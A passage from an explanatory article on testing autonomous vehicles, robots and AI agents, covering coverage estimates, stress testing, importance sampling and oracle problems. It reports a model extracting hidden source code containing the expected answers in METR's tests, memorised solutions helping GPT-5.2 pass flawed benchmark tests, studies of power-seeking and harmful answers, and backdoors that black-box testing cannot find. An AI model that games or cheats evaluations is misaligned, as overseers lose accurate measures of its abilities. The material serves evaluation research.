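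These percentages are shares of deliberately difficult test cases, so they do not show how often the systems would fail in traffic. The researchers did not test the software in commercial robotaxis, which may behave differently. Some of the irrational failures could also be due to chance if the same case gives different results on different runs. But a tester who skips the easier cases needs the assumption to be true every time, so an exception rate of even a few per cent is far too high.

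The second assumption the researchers checked is determinacy. If a car completes a manoeuvre safely, it should also do so when the test starts from an intermediate state of that first run. Otherwise testers cannot count those intermediate states as covered. Determinacy differs from determinism, because a program can respond identically every time it runs the same complete test and still behave differently when the test starts partway through.

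Carla's built-in autopilot failed this check at a junction with yield signs. In the first test, it started at 5 metres per second and accelerated through the junction ahead of another vehicle. After 2.7 metres it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second, and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres from the junction. When the researchers started a new test from that state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the two vehicles collided.

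All eight systems lacked determinacy when accelerating, and all except LGSVL lacked it when braking. For example, Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres.

The braking result may be less alarming than it looks, because a short delay before full braking could account for most of the difference. A car travelling at 27.5 metres per second covers 26 metres in just under a second, while the car that has slowed from 30 already has its brakes on. If the delay is the explanation, the testers' description of the state is incomplete, because it includes speed and position but not what the brakes are doing. A tester who recorded a safe stop from 30 metres per second and ticked off all lower speeds would still be wrong.

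Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design driving systems to be rational and determinate, so that testing a few hard cases would cover many others. For braking, it is enough that each step depends only on the current state, as when a car brakes at a constant rate. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end AI system. Their method also covers only simple scenarios with one conflict at a time, so even a system with both properties would need other tests for a crowded junction.

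### Estimating what the tests have not shown

If testers can't list all the situations or behaviours, they can use the ones they have seen to estimate how much they have missed. Suppose they run a software agent 200 times and record its path, the sequence of actions and tools it uses, each time. They find 40 distinct paths, of which 10 occurred once and 5 occurred twice.

The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next run will follow a new path is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of runs, here 10/200, or 5%. Any of the 200 runs could have come last, and in ten of them the agent took a path that occurred in no other run. If one of those ten had come last, its path would have been new.

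Ecologists use a related formula, Chao1, to estimate how many species live in an area from how often they have seen each one. If d is the number of species seen, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, the estimated total is

d + f₁² / (2f₂)

For the agent, this gives 40 + 100/10 = 50 paths, so about ten are still unseen. When many paths have occurred once and few have occurred twice, there are probably more that have not occurred at all.

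*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents after changes, uses Chao1 to measure path coverage. In this example, coverage would be 40 observed paths out of an estimated 50, or 80%. The measure can fall as testing continues. If run 201 reveals a new path, there are 41 observed paths, 11 of them seen once. The estimated total rises to 53.1 and coverage falls to 77%, even though the testers have seen more paths. This is reasonable for an estimate, but it could confuse a team with a target of 80%.

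The framework has four other coverage measures:

- the share of the agent's tools that the tests used
- the share of extreme tool inputs tried, such as empty lists
- the share of the intended language models tested
- a score for the number of different internal states reached.

To compute the score for states, the tester has to supply a constant, the number of states expected for that kind of agent. Reaching exactly that number gives a score of 63%, even if the expectation was wrong. Bhardwaj acknowledges that choosing the constant itself requires testing.

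He combines the five measures by taking their geometric mean, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. He also proposes that test suites with higher coverage find more faults, and refers to his experiments for confirmation. But the results he reports are the length, cost and speed of the agents' runs, not the number of faults found by suites with different coverage. Given the history of code and neuron coverage, the link between coverage and faults found needs evidence.

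These estimates can miss rare but severe paths. If the agent deletes a customer's records in 1 run out of 10,000, there is a 98% chance that this will not happen in 200 runs. Chao1 is calculated only from paths that were seen, so an unseen path does not affect it. For this reason, statisticians generally treat Chao1 as a lower bound. Suppose the agent has 1,000 rare paths, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Together they would account for 1% of runs, so about two of them would appear in 200 runs, among the ten paths seen once. Chao1 could still estimate 50 paths when there were over 1,000, and the reported coverage would be 80% when the true coverage was below 4%.

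Good-Turing is less vulnerable to this mistake because it estimates the probability of a new path, not the number of paths. But it doesn't measure consequences, so the 5% could be all harmless detours or could include the deleted records. Both estimates also assume that the test runs resemble real use, and they depend on what the tester counts as the same path. An agent that deletes the wrong file calls the same tools in the same order as one that deletes the right file, so path coverage would count the wrong deletion as a path the testers had already seen.

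## Can a directed search find the rare failures that ordinary sampling misses?

Measuring the rate of a failure that occurs once in a million runs takes far more tests than anyone would normally do. If the failure rate is p, n runs produce about np failures, and the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million failure, that means about 100 million runs, which would take about 190 years at one minute per run.

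A directed search tries to find failures in fewer runs by concentrating on situations where failure is more likely. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A programmer fixing the delivery robot needs an example of it failing, while a regulator deciding whether to allow it on the streets needs the probability. A hundred simulated accidents from a search don't provide that probability, because the search may have created situations that hardly ever occur.

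### Searching for a failure

Search methods score how close each run came to failing, because a pass or fail result alone doesn't help a tester decide where to look next. Under the eight-second rule, a run in which the nearest car was 12 seconds away when the robot left the kerb has a margin of four seconds, and a run in which it was 8.5 seconds away has a margin of half a second. A negative margin is a violation. The search program varies what the robot can't control, such as the car's speed or sensor noise, and builds on the variations that reduce the margin. Corso and colleagues call these variations disturbances.

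A program that accepts only improvements can get stuck. Suppose the margin shrinks as the car's speed rises to 15 metres per second, then grows because the robot is more cautious about fast cars, but at 25 metres per second the robot loses track of the car and drives out. The program would stop at 15 and never reach the failure. Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey, sometimes accepts a worse result so that the search can move on, though the worse the result, the less often it does so.

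The score also has to change as test conditions get closer to causing a failure. If the margin stays at four seconds in every run until one exact combination of rain, glare and a white van makes the robot fail, the scores can't guide the search, and it does no better than random sampling.

Even a successful search may find a failure that isn't useful. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many settings a search can almost always reach a failure, since an oncoming car can swerve into any vehicle's lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely failure.

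### Adaptive stress testing

One method treats the search as a game against the system under test. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

1. The simulator starts from a given situation.
2. At each time step the program chooses a disturbance, and the system under test responds to it.
3. The reward for that step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so an unusual disturbance costs more than a common one.
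4. If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a fixed bonus. If it doesn't, the program receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed a failure.
5. The program uses the total reward to decide what to try in later runs.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose a car can hit the robot either after three disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 10, or after a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The logarithms add up to −6.9 in the first case and −9.2 in the second. The search gets more reward for finding the first accident, which is ten times as likely.

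Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X has since become the standard replacing an older system, TCAS. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The researchers received ACAS X as a compiled program and couldn't read its internal state, so they let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, which allowed the search to return to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. But similar seeds don't produce similar flights, so the only way to learn what a seed did was to try it. The search divided its effort between sequences of seeds that had scored well and sequences it had rarely tried.

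For encounters between two aircraft, the search started from 100 situations drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic and simulated 2,000 flights from each. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. With three aircraft and 1,000 flights from each start, it found one in 25 of 100. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the search.

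The 18% is the success rate of the search, not a failure rate. In nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision about once every 5,700 encounters, roughly a thousandth of the search's rate.

One failure occurred because the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the first began its climb from below the other. In a three-aircraft encounter, all three received conflicting messages about which should climb, and ended up with the same instruction and no vertical separation. Many other cases depended on pilots flying in ways they rarely do, such as accelerating towards an aircraft they are about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider some of these even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots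 more careful.

Once the method finds a failure, it is designed to put the rest of its effort into making that failure more likely, so it may miss a different failure from the same start.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 near mid-air collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. The 28 came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so many were variations on the same encounter. The counts do agree with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X had between 17% and 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. The examples are probably more useful than the counts, because they showed that ACAS X, which alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary warnings, can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing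 or descending very fast.

### Estimating the failure rate with importance sampling

Importance sampling allows testers to run more of the dangerous situations and still estimate the failure rate in real use. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, and q(x) its probability in the tests. If the outcome depends only on the situation, the failure rate is the sum of p(x) over all situations in which the system fails. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change the sum:

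failure rate = sum over failing situations of q(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The right-hand side is an average over tests drawn from q, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) and each pass as zero. Testers can therefore estimate it by sampling from q, adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the number of runs.

Suppose low sun shines straight into the robot's camera in 1 of every 10,000 crossings, and the robot then sets off too early 1% of the time. If it never fails otherwise, the failure rate is one in a million. The tester runs 20,000 simulated crossings and includes low sun in half of them. Each crossing with low sun gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 100 of the 10,000 crossings with low sun fail, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is one in a million. With 100 failures, the relative error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 5,000 times as many runs for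 the same precision.

Corso and colleagues show that the theoretically best distribution for the tests would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in real use, and a single run would then give the exact failure rate. But constructing that distribution requires already knowing the failure rate, so in practice a method has to find many failures first and use them to work out where to sample.

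### When the tests miss a kind of failure

According to Corso and colleagues, importance sampling requires q, the distribution from which the tester draws runs, to be above zero wherever a failure can occur in real use. This condition is hard to check. If the tester runs only crossings with low sun, the estimate leaves out failures that occur in any other light, however many runs there are.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Suppose the robot also sets off too early whenever someone wheels a bicycle between it and the approaching car, which happens once in 100,000 crossings. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. The condition holds because the tester's 10,000 crossings without low sun could include such a bicycle, but there is a 90% chance that none does. If none does, the tester still reports one in a million, an eleventh of the true rate, with a 95%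 interval from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million.

If a bicycle does appear, the estimate is about nine times too high instead of too low. Each crossing without low sun has a weight of about 2, so one failure adds 2/20,000, or 100 in a million. The method is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but the tester runs it only once.

The tester calculates the interval from the failures that occurred, so it doesn't show that any were missed. A common check is the effective sample size, which estimates how many ordinary runs would give the same precision as the weighted runs. Here it is about 10,000 out of 20,000, which looks adequate. Corso and colleagues mention a proposal to combine importance sampling with ordinary random sampling, to limit the error from a badly chosen distribution. By the same reasoning as the 3/p rule, random sampling would need about 300,000 crossings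 for a 95% chance of encountering the bicycle, but it would work even if nobody had thought of bicycles.

### Accelerated testing of vehicles

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to road traffic. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, while aiming to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased. Such moments are rare in ordinary driving data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, the team removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and kept events such as another driver running a red light.

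They tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic. They report that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those rates, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

A few thousand miles could not replace the whole distance, because the acceleration applies only to crashes that the simulated vehicles can provoke. The original miles would also have included tyre failures and cameras blinded by the sun. The estimate is also wrong if the weights are wrong. If the driving data contain half as many red-light runners as real streets do, the estimated rate of crashes with them will be half what it should be, however many tests the researchers run.

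### Rare outputs of language models

A language model's inputs are texts, and changing one word can alter the output completely. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a model's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular token. They used three very small models and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random texts of each kind, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 for the test. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

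Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for texts that would produce the target token. Two others recorded the model's internal values or output scores on random texts, fitted a distribution to them, and calculated how often that distribution would lead to the target, so they didn't need to find a text that produced it. The better of these two split each record of internal values into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

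Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. The comparison is less certain for the rarest tokens. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion texts, so its "true" value is uncertain by about half. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They note that for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no text that triggers the output and so returns an estimate of zero. This error is especially serious in a safety test because it makes a possible failure look impossible.

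Parulekar and Liu propose a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For the delivery robot, a tester could run 1,000 crossings, keep the 100 with the smallest margins, generate 1,000 new variations that come at least as close to failing, and again keep the closest 100. If the 100 kept in the sixth round are the ones that fail, the estimated probability of failure is 1/10 to the sixth power, or one in a million. Parulekar and Liu apply this method to the model's internal values, which change smoothly, instead of to its text.

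When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on two of the three small models and nearly tied it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer.

All this work concerns single tokens from models far smaller than those in commercial use. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or a series of actions.

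Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied larger models that Anthropic released in 2024. A model may refuse a query a hundred times and comply on the next attempt, so they measured each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. If 100,000 users each send a query with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, there is still a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

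The researchers use the ten most dangerous queries in a small test to forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a large deployment is to produce a failure. They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 typically produces a failure with a probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 with a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and the forecast for 100,000 is about 1 in 60.

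To test this, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. About a third were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

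They also forecast whether instructions that set up a model for a particular job, such as sales or medicine, would lead it to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the power-seeking answer the more likely one.

These forecasts are useful but have two important limits. The largest deployment in the experiments was only about a thousand times the size of the test, while Jones and colleagues say that deployed models handle billions of queries a day. The test queries also came from the same source as the deployment queries, and the method doesn't account for real attackers changing their approach when an attempt fails.

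### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters. They say they can't tell whether none was possible from those starting conditions or the search missed one.

How much an empty search should reassure a tester depends on how likely it was to find a fault that was there. Let f be the probability, before the search, that the system has a certain fault, and d the probability that the search would find it. After an empty search, the probability that the fault exists is

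f(1 − d) / (1 − fd)

If the tester starts out 50% sure that there is a fault, this gives the following results.

| Chance that the search would find the fault | Probability of a fault after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The formula doesn't include the number of runs. Even a million runs provide very little evidence about whether a system has a fault if the search can hardly ever find it.

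Testers can estimate d by checking whether the search finds known faults, such as ones they have planted. If they plant 20 faults in the robot's crossing logic and the search finds 18, the best estimate of d is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If d is 68%, the probability of a fault after an empty search is 24% instead of 9%. Testers can also use old faults that engineers have since corrected. Lee and colleagues had some evidence of this kind, because their search independently found the problem with conflicting messages between three aircraft, which the ACAS X developers already knew about.

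The estimate applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones. A search that finds every reversed comparison in the crossing logic may be poor at finding the kind of child that the pedestrian detector misses. Jones and colleagues write that a search can miss a behaviour in a language model because it varies the wrong part of the input or settles on a result that is not the worst one.

Repeating a search that found nothing may add little evidence that the system has no fault. If a fault is 50% likely before testing and the search has a 50% chance of finding it, one empty search reduces the probability of a fault to 33%. A second empty search reduces it to 20% if its chance of finding the fault is independent of the first. But if the search always finds one half of the possible faults and never the other half, the second search adds nothing and the probability stays at 33%. A different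 kind of search would be more informative.

Developers are especially tempted to draw the wrong conclusion when they have used the search to improve the system. They collect the inputs that made a model misbehave, train the model on them, and search again. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. If the second search finds nothing, the model may only have become resistant to that method, so testers should measure d again on the retrained model before relying on the result.

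No feasible search can find the inputs that trigger some behaviours. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but it is easy to estimate that a random input will produce it with a probability of about 1 in 2^256, because the outputs behave as if they were random. Theoretical results also show that a model's developer can plant certain behaviours in it that no black-box testing could find with a feasible amount of computation.

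## How does a tester know whether the observed behaviour was right?

A tester may have a video of a crossing and every sensor reading from it, and still not know whether the robot should have waited for the cyclist. Testers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being the means of deciding whether behaviour was right. A search, like every other kind of test, can reveal only the failures that its oracle can detect.

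*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares real oracles with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Nobody has one except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only acceptable behaviour, and complete if it accepts all acceptable behaviour. Neither property is much use alone, because an oracle that rejects every run is sound and one that accepts every run is complete. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner describes oracles as useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

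The system's own record of whether it achieved its goal is a poor test of whether it behaved correctly. Judged by that record, the traffic-control agent that Winikoff and Cranefield describe, which turns every light green, would pass, and an agent that rightly gives up when a bridge is blocked would fail.

A system can take the right action even when it has made a mistake. Harel and colleagues imagine a factory delivery vehicle facing two posts that are slightly further apart than its own width. If it drives between them, it may have judged the gap correctly, or it may have misidentified one of the posts. A tester who watches only the vehicle's movements can't tell which, so the oracle also needs a record of what the vehicle perceived.

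*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of research on testing robots, notes that several different responses are often correct. A robot that finds a van parked in its way could pass on either side or wait. *MoDitector* (2025), a tool for testing driving systems, checks which module caused a crash by replacing the suspect module's output with a correct one and running the simulation again. For the planning module there were too many possible plans, so it used immediate braking. Braking is a reasonable way to find out whether a different plan would have prevented the crash, but a tester who used it as the general standard for correct behaviour would fail a car that steered safely around the obstacle.

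### Behaviour that nobody thought to forbid

A developer can say in one sentence that the delivery robot should take the parcel to the address and obey the traffic rules, but nobody can say as briefly what it should not do. Human operators used to meet unwritten requirements, many of which concerned things they would obviously never do. Fisher and colleagues give the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, which should never deliver radiation unless hospital staff have activated it. They also give the example of pilots, who know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts.

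Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the licences that people need for the same work. Examiners assume much about human candidates, such as common sense and a wish to stay alive, and developers would have to turn those assumptions into requirements. This should uncover many missing requirements, but it is less likely to uncover behaviour that no human driver would produce even by accident. In an example from Harel and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle repeats its route so precisely that it wears out the grass.

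Harel and colleagues also mention a vehicle that splashes passers-by, and one that startles people by appearing quietly beside them. People watching a simulation often notice such behaviour without looking for it, and can then add a requirement. Harel and colleagues think automating this detection would be impossible without an adequate specification of unexpected behaviour, which is a good reason for people to watch at least some runs.

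A partial solution for some software agents is to forbid every change that the task did not call for. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, does this by comparing the final database with the one a reference solution would have left. An agent that corrects a delivery address as asked but also cancels another order will fail, even though nobody wrote a rule against cancelling it. The method would not detect an agent that read out another customer's address, because that leaves the database unchanged. It also doesn't work for a robot on a street, where many things change during every run, mostly for reasons unrelated to the robot.

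### Assertions

An assertion is a condition that a program checks, such as the eight-second rule. Assertions take little computation to run, but many robots have few. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026), which presents a benchmark for repairs to robot navigation software, cites a catalogue of robot bugs in which only 15 of 156 runtime bugs came with a test that exercised them.

An assertion can be too weak. A robot that never moves satisfies "no collision", just as it satisfies the eight-second rule, and stopping the robot is often the easiest way to make a failure disappear. Tuzikov therefore also runs each repaired robot on a second mission, where it must still do what it did properly before the repair.

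An assertion can also be so strict that it rejects correct behaviour, even in carefully reviewed tests such as those in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports, and an agent solves a problem only if its code passes tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

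In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a solution that used a different name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't specify. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

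The auditors picked problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems alone make up 16.4% of the 500. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Flawed tests could account for most of the gap between the best agents and a perfect score.

Some agents passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its recorded reasoning included details from the release notes of the software it was correcting. A test that requires a name the task doesn't state favours a model that saw the original solution in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It has an interest in how its own models score, but it also created SWE-bench Verified and published examples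 that others can check. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Requirements with a numerical margin

Many requirements apply to a whole run rather than a single moment. Temporal logic expresses them with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, also provides a margin like those used to guide a directed search.

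Suppose the robot has to stay more than 2 metres from a pedestrian, and the trace contains one reading a second.

| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in metres | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Distance minus 2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The requirement is "always, distance > 2". For an "always" requirement, the margin is the smallest value in the bottom row, so the robot passes with 0.4 metres to spare. For an "eventually" requirement, the margin is the largest value. If the robot must also come within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian at some point, to let them take a parcel, the tester subtracts each distance from 2.5 and takes the largest result, which is 0.1 metres. When a run has to meet both requirements, the margin is the smaller of the two, here 0.1 metres. If one margin is in metres and the other in seconds, someone first has to decide how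 many seconds to treat as equal to one metre.

The arithmetic is exact, but the verdict may still be wrong because the formula uses only the readings. If the distance can change by up to 1.5 metres per second, it could have fallen from 2.4 to 1.9 metres in a third of a second, then risen to 2.9 metres by the next reading, two thirds of a second later. The robot would then have broken the rule even though both readings satisfied it. With ten readings a second, the distance could fall at most 7.5 centimetres below the lower of two neighbouring readings, so a margin of 0.4 metres would be safe.

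### Comparing one run with another

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, often none, and compares the two runs. The tester therefore does not need to state the correct output for either run. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of tests for robots built on the Robot Operating System, recommends the method for systems whose correct output is hard to specify in advance.

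A well-known example is *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which tested neural networks that steer a car from camera images. The researchers added rain, fog or blur to pictures of roads. Rain doesn't change the shape of a road, so the steering angle should stay roughly the same. They found thousands of violations of this rule in three networks from a public competition. The moral tests by Tang and colleagues, which changed only a pedestrian's age or gender, work the same way.

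Requiring a network to steer roughly the same way in the dry and wet pictures means choosing a tolerance. If it steers 4 degrees to the left in the dry picture and 5.5 degrees in the wet one, it fails with a tolerance of 1 degree but passes with 2. The relation may also be false. A careful driver slows down in heavy rain, so a tester who required the same speed in both runs would fail the safer car. A network can also satisfy the relation while being wrong in both pictures, for example by steering into the same ditch.

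Testers can also compare the system with another version, such as the previous release. This comparison can mislead because both versions may share a mistake, or the new version may behave differently but equally well. To judge a repair, Tuzikov's benchmark runs the repaired robot through each simulated mission three times and checks whether the measurements fall within limits based on the behaviour of a correct reference version.

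To test how well this works, Tuzikov wrote fake repairs for 11 bugs. Each removed the visible failure without correcting the defect, and the oracle accepted all 11. In one case, the original software crashed when someone set a certain parameter to zero, because it divided by that parameter. The correct repair replaced the zero with a permitted value. The fake one accepted any new setting, reported success and stored the number where no other code would read it. The robot still drove in much the same way, so measurements of its driving could not expose the fake.

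Tuzikov then compared the sets of runs statistically instead of checking each run against fixed limits. This caught 4 of the 11 fakes and accepted all 5 genuine repairs he had written as controls. A looser threshold caught 7 fakes but rejected one genuine repair. To catch the others, testers would have to record more of what happens inside the software, because no rule can separate two runs if the recorded data don't contain the difference. That limit is general, but the counts are small and come from a single-author preprint.

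Nondeterminism causes the opposite error, in which a correct repair is rejected. The benchmark requires a repair to pass all three runs, so a correct repair that passes 90% of the time has a 73% chance of being accepted.

### People and language models as judges

Barr and colleagues write that a person is the last resort when no automatic oracle is good enough. People know many expectations that nobody has written down, and can object to splashing a pedestrian without having a rule about puddles. They are also slow, and one person would need about 42 40-hour weeks to watch 100,000 one-minute crossings.

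Experts also miss flaws in tests. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems, looking specifically for unfair tests. They missed all 82 flawed problems. The later audit used at least six engineers per problem and another team to confirm any flaws they reported.

A language model can read a trace in seconds and judge it against a written description of the task, but it typically errs by accepting runs that only look successful. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such judges with human experts on 1,302 records of agents using websites. Even the most precise judge was wrong about three in ten of the runs it passed, according to the experts. The websites' rule-based checks tended instead to fail runs that the experts considered successful. Newer models may be better judges,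 but testers would need to measure that for their own tasks. If the judge and the agent are the same model, they may misunderstand the task in the same way.

Testers also use language models to write oracles, for example by asking for assertions that fit a description of the program. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies of such methods. Of these, 44 reported that the model asserted behaviour the system doesn't have. Assertions that were missing or too weak to catch faults were reported in 38 studies, and only 11 reported assertions so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. These are counts of studies, not error rates, and according to the review, problems may be more common than reported.

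A judge also needs a rule for what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time, so the result depends on whether runs with cheating count as completions.

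| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. Scoring the cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Scoring it as failure may underestimate the model, which could perhaps have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the affected runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. Its usual rule seems the best of the three for most purposes, because someone who hires a programmer wants the program, not a stolen copy of the answer, but it still depends on detecting the cheating.

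### When most flagged runs are false alarms

An oracle with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the failures it reports. Suppose the delivery robot fails in 1 of every 1,000 crossings, and the oracle wrongly flags 1% of the good runs and misses 20% of the bad ones. In 100,000 crossings, the oracle would on average flag 80 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good runs, so about 93% of the failures it reported would be false alarms.

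| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged runs, about 1 in 13, are real failures. The tester would also record a failure rate of 1.08%, nearly eleven times the true rate.

The same oracle would work quite well for a worse robot. If 1 crossing in 10 failed, it would flag 8,000 bad runs and 900 good ones, so about 90% of its flags would be real. An oracle that works well early in a project can therefore produce mostly false alarms after the developers have removed most of the faults.

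A tester who knows both error rates can correct the flagged share to get the true failure rate, which is (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (share of bad runs caught − false-alarm rate). In this example, (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the tester believed that rate was 0.9%, the same test results would give a failure rate of 0.23%, and at 1.1% the answer would be negative.

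Checking the flagged runs by hand is more reliable. At a minute each, one person could separate the 80 real failures from the rest in about 18 hours. This wouldn't find the 20 failures that the oracle missed, which are among the 98,921 passes. A random sample of 1,000 passes has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

Testers can check an oracle before relying on it by giving it runs whose correct verdict is already known. Chen (2026) did this with τ-bench in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. The oracle must pass a run that follows the reference solution and fail one in which the agent says the right things but makes none of the required changes to the database.

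These checks and others exposed a serious error in Chen's own results. To find the correct final state, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database and runs the reference solution on it, but doesn't restore the agent's final state afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which uses the first verdict and doesn't read the database again. Chen's program scored each run again after it had ended, so the second scoring compared the reference solution's result with itself.

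The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%. When Chen repeated the agents' recorded actions on a clean database and scored the results correctly, the rate fell to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points across agents, enough to change which agent ranked first.

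## Do results from a test setting hold in real use?

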